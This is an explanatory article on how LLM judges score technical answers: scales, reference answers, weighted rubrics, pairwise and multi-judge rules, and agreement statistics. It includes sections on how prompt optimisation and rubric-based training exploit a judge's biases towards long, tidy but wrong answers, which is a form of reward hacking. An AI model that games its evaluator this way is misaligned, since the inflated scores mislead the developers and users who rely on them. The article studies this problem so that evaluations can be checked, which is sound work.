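# LLM judges of technical answers: how they score, and what happens when prompts are optimised for the score

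## What an LLM judge is and how its score becomes a target

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an answer, usually one written by another language model. The score is used in place of a human expert's verdict. Developers use judges to compare models, monitor products and check whether changes to a system improved its answers. Some also pass the score to a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the changes that raise the score. The score's accuracy then matters much more, because any error in it affects the answers themselves. Answers to technical and specialist questions are hard to judge because they can be fluent and thorough but wrong.

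### Two answers to one question

Suppose an engineer runs a web service whose memory use climbs all day until the process crashes. She gives a language model the code and asks why. The code stores every response in a dictionary, under a key that includes the exact time of the request, and never deletes an entry.

Answer A explains in two sentences that the timestamp makes every key unique, so the dictionary grows with each request, and recommends removing the timestamp from the key and limiting the dictionary's size. Answer B fills a page with headings, a numbered plan, a table of settings and a checklist. It attributes the problem to the garbage collector, the part of the runtime that frees memory a program can no longer reach, and recommends running it more often. This cannot work because the collector frees only objects that nothing refers to, and the dictionary still refers to everything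 stored in it. An engineer in a hurry might well try B first, even though A is right.

The *task model* writes the answers. It follows a *task prompt*, a set of instructions that stays the same for every question and might begin "You help engineers diagnose faults in running systems". The judge receives the question, an answer and its own instructions, the *judge prompt*, which specify what to look for and what form the verdict should take. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for OpenAI's developers, includes a real judge prompt that gives the model the role of an expert evaluator of technical summaries. The model must judge whether a summary preserves the important technical facts of its source and return a single number between 0 and 1. With other judge prompts, the judge chooses the better of two answers or goes through a list of criteria.

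Whatever the format, the score should measure the quality of a technical answer, mainly whether it is correct, sufficient and usable. Length, layout, tone and vocabulary are *surface features*, which can change while the technical content stays the same. An editor could cut B to two sentences and it would still be wrong. Surface features have some value, since clear headings help a tired reader, but they become a problem when the score depends on them instead of on correctness.

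### Why developers use judges at all

A developer can ask an expert to grade twenty answers, but a benchmark can produce thousands. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 737 free-text legal questions to 15 models, which would have left lawyers with about 11,055 answers to grade. Some answers also can't be tested quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies have put to work, describes coding as a rare case in which compilers and test suites give fast feedback. An insurance system's mistakes may show up only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. The memory question falls between these cases. The engineer can apply a fix and watch the graph for a day, but nobody can do that for every answer in a large test set.

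Older automatic measures, of which BLEU and ROUGE are the best known, count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they reward similar wording. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If a correct forty-word reply contains all five words of a five-word reference in order, its recall is 1 because it covers the whole reference, but its precision is 0.125 because only 5 of its 40 words belong to the match. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, is about 0.22. Researchers who use ROUGE-L to detect factual errors often set the pass mark at 0.3, so this correct reply would fail because of its length.

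*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 200 answers to factual search questions, each checked by three people. ROUGE's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.142, and the LLM judge's was 0.723. The gap would probably be narrower on ordinary answers, because the researchers built the sample around cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Answers to short factual questions are also easier to judge than an answer about a memory leak. Still, the comparison explains why developers moved to LLM judges, since metrics like ROUGE were often worse.

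*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and its first systematic study. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and used GPT-4 to judge chatbots' replies because human evaluation was "exceptionally slow and costly". GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. Preference is a looser standard than correctness, however, because a human and the judge can both prefer a technical answer that doesn't work.

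LLM judges have since become common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, developers described how they evaluated 31 systems in use. Of these systems, 52% had an LLM judge and 74% had people checking outputs. Among the teams interviewed for the paper, every one that used a judge also had human reviewers.

### A score can be steady and wrong

Suppose a judge rates answer B at 9 out of 10, but an expert would rate it at 2. If the developer runs the judge a hundred times and gets a 9 each time, the score is perfectly *reliable*, meaning consistent across repeated runs. But it has no *validity* for this answer, because it does not measure the answer's quality.

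Measurement theory, which comes from the social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity by the kind of error involved. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error makes repeated measurements differ and so concerns reliability, while systematic error pushes them all the same way and concerns validity. Averaging repeated runs reduces only random error. If an answer deserves a 2 but a judge's scores scatter around 9 with a standard deviation of one point, averaging 25 independent runs reduces the standard deviation to a fifth of a point, but the average is still about seven points too high.

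An LLM judge can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two models that almost always gave the same verdict on repeated runs but strongly favoured the answer in a particular position.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. The judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit to the answer leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and it should change when an edit changes the correct verdict. *S* is the probability that the verdict holds under the first kind of edit, and *R* is the probability that it changes under the second. A valid judge needs both to be high. A judge that always returns the same verdict, which the paper compares to a thermometer welded to one reading, has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. A judge whose verdict flips at every edit has *S* = 0 and *R*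 = 1. A simple average gives both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting *S* and *R* separately.

On the memory question, removing the headings from answer B should not change its score, but replacing "dictionary" with "garbage collector" in answer A should lower its score sharply. The size of an edit doesn't show how much the score should change, since two words can make a correct diagnosis wrong and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The effect should also depend on the criterion, so a change in tone should affect a score for politeness but not a score for correctness.

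Most research on judges has been about the first condition. Zheng and colleagues defined *verbosity bias* as a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. A judge without this bias could still miss the error in answer B.

### From measuring to choosing

A developer who scores 500 answers once and records the average is using the judge to take a measurement. If the judge scores every answer one point too high, the average is one point too high, but the difference between two models' averages is still correct and the answers themselves are unchanged. If the developer then uses the scores to decide which answers or prompts to keep, the judge's errors help determine which ones are kept.

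An LLM judge can be adequate for measuring the quality of answers but still be poor at choosing the best one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Landesberg writes that teams often assume a judge with this level of correlation is safe to optimise against. But when he used the scores to pick the best of the four answers to each prompt, he gained only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have brought.

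The overall correlation was higher partly because some prompts drew weak answers from every candidate and others drew strong ones, and the judge's scores followed those differences fairly well. Picking a winner depends on differences among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs, which made picking a winner harder. Landesberg gives an example of four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, yet the overall correlation can still be high if the judge handles other prompts well. Because the prompts were general and the reference scores are not expert grades, the 21% does not carry over to technical answers, but the mechanism should.

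It applies to prompt optimisation in particular, because a fair comparison of two task prompts runs both on the same questions. The difficulty of the questions then cancels out, leaving the difference the prompts made.

The search itself has four steps:

1. **Propose a prompt.** A program, usually with a language model inside it, writes a new version of the task prompt.
2. **Generate answers.** The task model answers a set of questions under the new version.
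3. **Score them.** The judge scores each answer, and the program averages the scores.
4. **Keep the winner.** If the average beats the best so far, the new prompt replaces the old one, and the program returns to step 1.

DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization*, part of the documentation for a widely used toolkit, describes the same core for all of its optimisers: run the program many times and keep the version that scores best. The developer supplies the "metric", a function that defines what better means, and an LLM judge is one of the options. For long answers, DSPy recommends checking several properties, quite possibly with a language model's help. In the tutorial by Kwatra and colleagues, the loop rewrites the instructions of a model that summarises drug-manufacturing documents. It stops once a combined score, to which the judge contributes alongside three simpler checks,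 passes a threshold such as 0.8, or after a set number of attempts. (According to OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* page, the company scheduled the evaluation platform behind that tutorial to shut down on 30 November 2026. The loop does not depend on it.)

Automatic prompt search was still uncommon in late 2025. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, developers of 9% of 53 systems reported using a prompt optimiser, and most of the rest wrote their prompts by hand, sometimes with help from a language model.

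Suppose the loop compares two task prompts on the memory question. One reads "Name the most likely cause and the fix, briefly" and tends to produce answers like A. The other is a request for a comprehensive, structured report and tends to produce answers like B. If the judge gives A a 6 and B a 9, step 4 keeps the second prompt. From then on, every user gets reports, whatever they asked about, and the next round of the search starts from that prompt. Testing on more questions would help if the judge's errors were random, since they would largely cancel out, but a consistent bias towards long, orderly answers favours the same prompt on question after question.

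In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes running loops of this kind for months on contract review and code assessment. He concluded that the search exploits the judge's errors instead of averaging them out. He reports that the components worked as specified, but the assumption "that the score meant what we thought it meant" failed. This is one engineer's report on his own systems, but nothing in the four steps would have corrected that assumption, because no step checks whether the service stopped crashing.

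### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Goodhart's law* is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case that fits LLM judges closely. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Length then correlates with quality, and an automatic scorer that has learned to reward length will do fairly well on ordinary answers. Selecting for high scores then makes answers longer without making them better, so length no longer correlates with quality.

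DSPy's own tutorial has a deliberately simple example of the same problem. The task is to write haiku that evoke a season without naming it, and the metric gives full marks to any text that doesn't name the season. This is a reasonable quick check on honest attempts at haiku, but it is useless as a target because a blank page gets full marks.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law's effect depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. The effect can be very weak, or it can reverse the relation between score and goal among the top scorers. The law therefore doesn't prove that optimising against a judge must fail. Landesberg's judge, despite its faults, still chose better than chance. A search may raise the score by improving the answers, by changing only their surface, or by making them worse, so showing that the answers have improved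 requires evidence besides the score.

Researchers have gathered such evidence in several ways, each addressing a different part of the question. Comparisons with expert grades measure how often a judge and a specialist agree on existing answers, before any prompt has been optimised for the score. Experimenters also edit answers, padding a correct one or planting an error in a polished one, to find out which features change the score. Theorists work out what happens when someone maximises an imperfect measure, given assumptions about its errors that real judges may or may not meet. The most direct test is to run the four-step loop against a judge and then check the winning prompt's answers by other means, such as known solutions or expert review. Training experiments use the score to adjust the task model itself, which allows larger changes than a new prompt does. They are therefore better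 at showing how far score and quality can diverge than at predicting the results of a prompt search. Case reports from engineers like Wahi can show that a particular failure happens in practice, but not how often.

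## Turning a technical answer into a number

A judge writes text, and the developer has to decide how to turn that text into a score. The judge may write a grade from 0 to 10, a list of yes/no verdicts or the letter of the better answer. A program then converts this output to a number and combines it with others. Each of these choices can change which answer ranks higher. For example, of the two answers to the memory question, answer A names the right cause in two sentences, while answer B fills a well-organised page with the wrong one.

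### A grade on a scale

In the simplest design, the developer prompts the judge for a grade: "Rate this answer from 0 to 10 for how well it solves the engineer's problem." If the judge again gives A a 6 and B a 9, B wins by three points. The judge must work out for itself why the memory grows, what matters in an answer and how many points to deduct for a wrong cause. If it lacks the knowledge of garbage collection needed to detect B's error, nothing in the prompt will help. Some developers have the judge write its reasons, or its own solution, before the grade. This may change the grade, but it doesn't supply facts that the judge lacked.

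A single grade also hides how close the judge came to giving a different one. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *G-Eval* (2023) introduced a grading method that uses these probabilities. The prompt defines the task and the criteria, the model writes its own list of evaluation steps, and a scoring function multiplies each possible grade by its probability and adds up the results:

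score = Σ (grade × probability of that grade)

Suppose the judge puts 70% on a grade of 6 and 30% on 7 for A. A's score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3. For B, suppose it puts 60% on 9 and 40% on 2, perhaps because it only partly detected the error. B's score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. A now wins narrowly, even though the most probable grades are still 6 for A and 9 for B. This works only if the judge puts enough probability on a low grade for B. If it instead puts 95% on 9 and 5% on 8, B scores 8.95 and wins easily.

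The weighted score can fall between two grades, which breaks many of the ties that were a problem with Landesberg's judge. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, gives the example of a judge that assigns 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, for a weighted score of 34. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighting as an optional step in G-Eval for developers who have access to the token probabilities.

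Without the formula, the judge's *temperature* determines how much of this doubt a developer sees. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable token. At temperature 0, the judge always writes its most probable grade, so B gets a 9 on every run and the judge looks consistent. At temperature 1, it writes each grade as often as the probabilities imply, so B gets a 9 in about six runs out of ten and a 2 in the other four. The average of many runs approaches 6.2, the figure that the formula gives in a single call. If the judge writes reasons first, the final probabilities depend on those reasons, which can vary between runs. Repeated runs capture that variation too, but a single call does not.

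A majority vote discards the judge's uncertainty, which averaging keeps in the score. With the same probabilities, B gets at least two 9s in three runs about 65% of the time, and with enough runs 9 almost always wins the vote. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, ran each of their judges three times on 30 questions and took the majority verdict. Few verdicts changed between runs, and running a judge that consistent three times adds little. Agreement across the three runs, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

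### Comparison with a reference answer

If a question has a known answer, the developer can show it to the judge as a reference. In the strictest version, the judge checks only whether each answer matches the reference, and the score for a set of questions is the share of answers that match. *Stream Aligner* (2025), a paper on correcting a model's output sentence by sentence, used GPT-4 to grade mathematics answers this way.

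Suppose a colleague who has fixed the memory problem writes the reference answer: "The timestamp makes every key unique, so the dictionary never stops growing. Take the timestamp out of the key and cap the dictionary's size." A agrees with it and scores 1. B names a different cause and scores 0. Scoring B no longer requires knowledge of how garbage collectors work, because the judge only has to detect that two texts name different causes.

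Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, tested the two ends of such a scale. Their benchmark has 81 German public-law exam cases, each with an expert's solution, and three judges grade a model's essay against that solution from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The expert's own solution, submitted as if a model had written it, scored 100 out of 100 on every case. A copy of the case facts scored 0, and so did the solution to a different case, although it was competent legal prose full of citations. Al Zubaer and colleagues point out that these are easy tests, since a judge that has the right solution needs no legal judgement to spot an essay about something else. The results don't show that an essay at 60 is twice as good as one at 30. Eleven possible grades also limit how much a score can convey about a long essay, and the experts' solutions average 7,080 words.

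A reference answer can make the judge reject a correct answer. Suppose answer C also blames the timestamp, but recommends deleting the dictionary. This works if the service keeps old responses only to reuse them, because no two requests share a key and so the service never reuses anything. But C neither changes the key nor caps the size, so a judge that compares it strictly with the reference may score it 0, the same as B.

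Developers usually respond by instructing the judge to accept sound alternatives. For instance, the GPBam judge prompt allows credit for departures from the expert's solution if they are legally sound. The judge then has to assess whether a departure is sound, which requires the kind of knowledge the reference answer was supposed to supply.

### Coverage of teaching points

Agreement with a reference answer can also be a matter of degree. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, graded answers by how well they covered an expert's teaching points. The expert had answered 170 questions that students asked during a Python course. The judge sees the expert's answer and the answer under test, but not the student's question. It lists the core points of the expert's answer, the points that the other answer lacks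 and the points that it adds. It then writes a short justification and gives a grade from 0 to 5:

- **5:** covers everything in the expert's answer or offers an equivalent solution.
- **4:** covers all the core ideas, but adds or lacks a detail.
- **3:** has the main ideas, but adds a few details or lacks one significant step.
- **2:** overlaps in part, but is too wordy, raises unrelated issues or lacks two or more key points.
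- **1:** overlaps very little, or contains incorrect information.
- **0:** is entirely unrelated, incorrect or misleading, and has none of the key points.

A grade of 3 or more means the answer is fit to show to a student. When the colleague's answer is the reference, answer A gets a 5 because it covers both the unique keys and the missing limit. Answer B covers neither and gives a different cause, so it gets a 0. Answer C can get a 5 as an equivalent solution, but only if the judge, which has not seen the code, recognises it as one.

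The scale penalises additions because Van Mullem and colleagues had found that models often wrote long answers with material the student didn't need, which could distract or confuse them. This sensibly guards against answers like B, but it can also penalise good advice. In their worked example, a student's program for the distance between two points on the Earth converted angles to radians without storing the results. The model's answer corrected this and added that the student should round the final distance instead of cutting off the decimals. The judge treated the rounding advice as an unrelated extra and gave the answer a 4, as did a human expert.

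But the exercise asked for a distance rounded to the nearest whole number, and the student's program cut off the decimals. The model had found a second bug, which caused a wrong result whenever the decimal part was a half or more. The model lost a mark because the reference answer did not mention that bug. One expert wrote all the reference answers, and Van Mullem and colleagues acknowledge that these may not cover every possible solution.

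### Weighted criteria

Another way to put expert knowledge into the prompt is to write a rubric. For each question, somebody lists criteria that a good answer should meet, together with faults that it should avoid, and gives each one a weight. The judge only answers yes or no to each item, and a program does the arithmetic. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula in a common form:

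score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer who doesn't know why the service crashes writes the first five criteria in this table, and then the colleague who fixed the crash adds the last two.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a cause and explains how it makes memory grow | +5 | met | met |
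| Sets out the fix in numbered steps | +3 | not met | met |
| Lists the settings to change | +2 | not met | met |
| Explains how to check that the fix worked | +3 | not met | met |
| Recommends buying more memory | −2 | avoided | avoided |
| Identifies the timestamp in the key as the cause | +10 | met | not met |
| Blames the garbage collector | −5 | avoided | not avoided |

The absolute weights of the developer's five criteria add up to 15. A earns 5 for naming a cause and 2 for not recommending more memory, so its score is 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47. B earns 5 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 15, so its score is 15 ÷ 15 = 1.00. The judge's verdicts are all correct, but B, the wrong answer, still gets full marks because no criterion depends on what the cause is.

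The seven criteria are worth 30 points in total. A earns another 10 for the timestamp and 5 for not blaming the garbage collector, so it scores 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73. B earns nothing more and scores 15 ÷ 30 = 0.50. A overtakes B because it gains 15 points from the new criteria and was only 8 behind. If the colleague had given those criteria a combined weight of less than 8, B would have stayed ahead. B still gets half the marks even though its advice can't work, because credit for layout and completeness partly makes up for naming the wrong cause.

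Applying a rubric like the colleague's is much easier for the judge than giving a bare grade, because the judge only has to check whether the answer attributes the crash to the timestamp. With a criterion such as "The explanation is technically accurate", the judge would have to work out the cause itself. The judge can still misapply a specific criterion. If it wrongly credits B with the timestamp criterion, perhaps because B mentions the dictionary somewhere, B scores 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 and overtakes A again.

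How often a judge makes such errors depends heavily on the model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on medical criteria with the majority view of three stronger models. GPT-5 credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 4.4% of all its verdicts, compared with 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model. Both figures would be higher as a share of only the criteria that the answers failed.

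The best-known benchmark of this type is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that, in the official protocol, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately. Unlike the formula above, HealthBench gives an answer no points for avoiding a fault and deducts points for committing one. The program then divides the total by the positive points available.

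In the seven-criterion example the positive points add up to 23. A earns 5 + 10 = 15 and scores 15 ÷ 23 = 0.65. B earns 13, loses 5 for blaming the garbage collector and scores 8 ÷ 23 = 0.35. The two rules agree on the order here, but not on a blank page. Under HealthBench's rule a blank page scores 0. Under the other formula it avoids both faults and scores 7 ÷ 30 = 0.23. (This could not happen in Mahmoud and colleagues' own data, which contained no negative criteria.)

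A very bad answer can score below zero on HealthBench. The program averages the conversations' scores, weighting them equally, and then limits the average to the range from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer therefore cancels some of the credit from good ones. Scores of 0.8 and −0.4 average 0.2, whereas raising the negative score to zero before averaging would give 0.4.

**Broad dimensions.** Some benchmarks use a few general headings instead of criteria written for each question. In *BenGER*, a 2026 benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives a reference solution and grades the answer on several dimensions, for a total of up to 100 points. A table converts the total to the 0–18 scale of German law exams, where 4 is a pass and a raw score of 50 is enough to reach it. If A's 0.73 and B's 0.50 were raw scores of 73 and 50, both would pass, and a developer who looked only at the pass rate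 would see no difference between them.

Granqvist and colleagues score each dimension separately in their evaluation of ChatInvent, an assistant that AstraZeneca's chemists use to design molecules and plan their synthesis. The judge labels each answer's completeness, relevancy and structural clarity, and most labels convert to 0, 0.5 or 1. A fourth dimension is whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope, and doing too little or too much both count as 0. B would get full marks for structural clarity, but these could not make up for a 0 on completeness. Each question comes with a note on what the answer should include, so the judge does not have to rely only on its own knowledge of chemistry. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks whether the assistant used the right software tools.

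### The better of two answers

The judge can also read two answers side by side and pick one. This avoids having to define what a 7 means, and can reveal differences that separate grades would miss. But the verdict carries less information, because a narrow win counts the same as a clear one and one of two wrong answers can still win. Unless the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge still has to identify the cause of the crash, as it does for a bare grade. If it picks B for being more thorough, B has a win rate of 100% on this question and A has 0%.

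Over many questions, the win rate depends on how the developer counts ties, so it means little without its formula. Suppose a new prompt wins 40 of 100 comparisons against the old one, ties 35 and loses 25. *ARGS* (2024), a paper on steering a model's choice of words, reports wins and ties together, which would give 75%. Counting a tie as half a win gives (40 + 17.5) ÷ 100 = 57.5%. *Stream Aligner* subtracts losses from wins, which would give (40 − 25) ÷ 100 = 15%. If every comparison were a tie, the three methods would give 100%, 50% and 0%.

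Many judges also favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. ARGS put the answers in random order, so that the bias roughly cancels over many questions. Another method is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and record a win only when it picks the same answer both times. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, the result is a tie. Neither method affects a preference for long or tidy answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length or tidiness.

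### Several judges

Developers often use several models as judges, hoping their errors will differ. Suppose three judges give answer A scores of 6, 7 and 8. Two give answer B a 9, while the third recognises the error in B and gives it a 2.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6 + 7 + 8) ÷ 3 = 7.0 | (9 + 9 + 2) ÷ 3 = 6.7 | A |
| Median | 7 | 9 | B |
| Minimum | 6 | 2 | A |

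The median limits the effect of one unusual grade, but here the unusual grade is the correct one. The minimum lets a single judge set the score, which helps when only that judge catches an error but hurts when that judge is wrong. If one judge wrongly gave A a 1, A would score 1 and lose to B, whatever grades the other judges gave.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) chose the minimum in *LEXam*. Their benchmark draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich and includes 2,841 open questions with professors' model answers. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the judge prompt and revised it until the grades satisfied them. Under the prompt, the judge must follow the structure of the professor's answer and mark down errors such as invented statute citations. Setting the size of the penalties was one of the main difficulties.

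Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each grade an answer, then used the lowest grade. This was meant to limit the advantage an answer gets when the judge is the model that wrote it or a closely related one. When they compared four judges, GPT-4o gave the highest grades, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter.

The choice of judge strongly affects the published score. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-32B on 2,541 questions, using LEXam's original task and judge prompts. The model scored 60.99 out of 100 when it judged its own answers, 55.78 when DeepSeek-V3 judged them, and 45.15 under LEXam's method of taking the lowest of three judges' scores.

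Taking the lowest grade for each answer can give an average well below any single judge's average, because judges disagree about which answers are poor. If one judge gives two answers 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.8, each judge's average is 0.6, but the average of the lowest grades is 0.4.

GPBam uses the median of its three judges' scores. The judges ranked the 32 models in mostly the same order but gave them different scores. The top model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70.12, 74.32 and 90.49 with the three judges, and its official score is 76.42. LEXam's rule would have given it at most 70.12. The differences between judges varied by model, and at the bottom of the table they were never more than 4.6 points. The gaps between models therefore depended on the judge too. Claude Opus 5 led the second-best model by about 8 points with one judge and 13 with another.

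HealthBench scores show the same problem. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical language models, replaced the original judge, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B. OpenAI had reported a score of 53.0 for its model gpt-oss-120b at a low reasoning setting. When MeditronFO ran the same model at the same setting, Gemma scored the answers at 59.9. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which often credited unmet criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, scored the same answers at 69.3.

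Subtracting a constant would not correct the difference between Gemma's and GPT-4.1's scores. On a subset of general criteria that physicians had agreed on, Gemma was stricter, giving 84.2 against GPT-4.1's 90.6. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when they are scored by the same judge.

The developer also has to decide how many answers to score. A task model run at a temperature above 0 writes a different answer each time, so one answer per question may make a prompt look better or worse than it is. Measuring this variation requires scoring several answers to each question, rather than grading one answer several times. To compare prompts, Elganayni and colleagues had the task model answer each question four times, scored every answer with the judge at temperature 0 and averaged the scores.

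### Verdicts that a program cannot read

Sometimes the judge does not return a usable verdict. It may refuse, reach its output limit before giving a grade, or write "between 7 and 8" where the program expects one number. The developer must decide in advance how to score these cases. Suppose the judge grades 100 answers, and the 90 readable verdicts average 0.60. Counting the other ten as 0 gives an overall score of 0.54, leaving them out gives 0.60, and counting them as 0.5 gives 0.59. If the program counts unreadable verdicts as passes, the score rises to 0.64, so a prompt can score higher by confusing the judge.

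Researchers handle missing scores in different ways. *RLCD* (2023) used GPT-4 to compare answers in pairs, and gave each answer 0.5 when its program could not find a preference in GPT-4's reply. In most of these cases, GPT-4 had either refused or stated no preference. GPBam leaves out missing grades and takes the median of the rest.

Leaving verdicts out can distort the results if the missing ones differ from the rest. In Granqvist and colleagues' study, two of the 30 questions triggered Claude Opus 4.7's content filter, probably because they concerned drug-like molecules and chemical reactions. The researchers could evaluate that judge only on the other 28, so its results exclude some of the material a drug-discovery assistant has to handle.

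*MeditronFO* measured how much such a rule can matter, although its program read multiple-choice answers directly, without a judge. The program looked for a letter after the word "Answer" and counted a response without one as wrong. Under this rule, medical training raised OLMo-2-32B's score by 4.92 points. Under a more lenient program, which also accepted other ways of stating the choice, the gain was only 1.66 points. The strict program couldn't read 6.4% of the model's answers before training, against 0.6% after. About two-thirds of the apparent gain came from this difference in format. Another model lost 0.15 points under the strict program but gained 1.70 under the lenient one.

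## Studies comparing judge scores with expert grades

The most direct way to check an LLM judge is to have experts grade the same answers, then compare their grades with the judge's scores. Ideally, the experts follow the same criteria as the judge and don't see its scores or one another's grades.

How closely a judge agrees with experts depends as much on the choice of answers as on the judge. Almost any judge can tell a good answer from a blank one, so agreement is high when the sample contains many very poor answers. It is also high when nearly every answer is right, because a judge that accepts everything will then agree with the experts most of the time. Researchers also report different statistics, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

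### What the statistics measure

Suppose an expert grades five answers 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. *Exact agreement*, the share of identical grades, is zero. The *mean absolute error*, the average size of the difference, is 3 points. But the *rank correlation*, which compares only the order of the answers, is 1, the highest possible value.

This judge would be excellent for choosing between answers, since it ranks them in the same order as the expert. But it would be a poor guide to whether an answer is good enough to send to a customer, because with a pass mark of 6 it passes four of the five answers, while the expert passes two. Conversely, if every answer deserves a 6 or a 7, a judge that always gives 6.5 is never more than half a point off, but it can't put any two answers in order.

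The *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between graders. In its usual form it counts a constant gap as disagreement, so the judge in the example gets 0.56 even though it ranks the answers perfectly. Researchers often calculate it for the experts alone, to check how far their grades can serve as a standard.

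The *alternative-annotator test*, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks whether a judge could take an expert's place. It leaves out one expert, treats the remaining experts' grades as the standard, and counts how often the judge comes at least as close to that standard as the missing expert did. The test gives the judge a small allowance because a judge costs less than an expert. It repeats this comparison for every expert, then calculates the *winning rate*, the share of experts whom the judge matched or beat. A judge passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5.

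### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when they have only two verdicts to choose from. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As with Fleiss's kappa, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, published a table that shows how the calculation works. Their benchmark contains questions that people sent to South Korea's fire agency about safety regulations, with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o received a question, the official reply and a model's answer. It wrote 1 if the answer was factually correct and covered enough of the official reply, and 0 if not. Two of the researchers then rated a set of answers themselves:

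| | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of answers (61.2 + 27.1). If they had marked the same proportions correct and incorrect, but independently of each other, they would both have marked 44.7% of answers correct (0.621 × 0.720) and 10.6% incorrect (0.379 × 0.280). Chance agreement is therefore 55.3%. Kappa, the gain over chance agreement as a fraction of the largest possible gain, is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

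Kappa treats the two kinds of error alike, although they have very different consequences when a program selects for high scores. The raters called 28.0% of the answers incorrect and 72.0% correct. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, which is about 3% of those the raters called incorrect (the *false-positive rate*). It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, which is 15% of those they called correct. If the two error cells were swapped, so that the judge wrongly accepted 10.8% of all answers and wrongly rejected 0.9%, agreement would still be 88.3% and kappa would still be 0.74, but the false-positive rate would be 28%. A prompt search could exploit this second judge far more easily.

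Most wrong rejections occurred when the official reply was short and the model's answer added correct detail. The wrong acceptances tended to be generic answers that left out something specific, such as the ministry responsible. GPT-4o had written the answers it was judging, so its strictness outweighed any bias towards its own work. The two raters were not legal specialists, but they had the official replies and the relevant statutes, and their verdicts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88. The table therefore shows that the judge could compare an answer with an official reply almost as well as a careful lay reader, which is an easier task than judging the law unaided.

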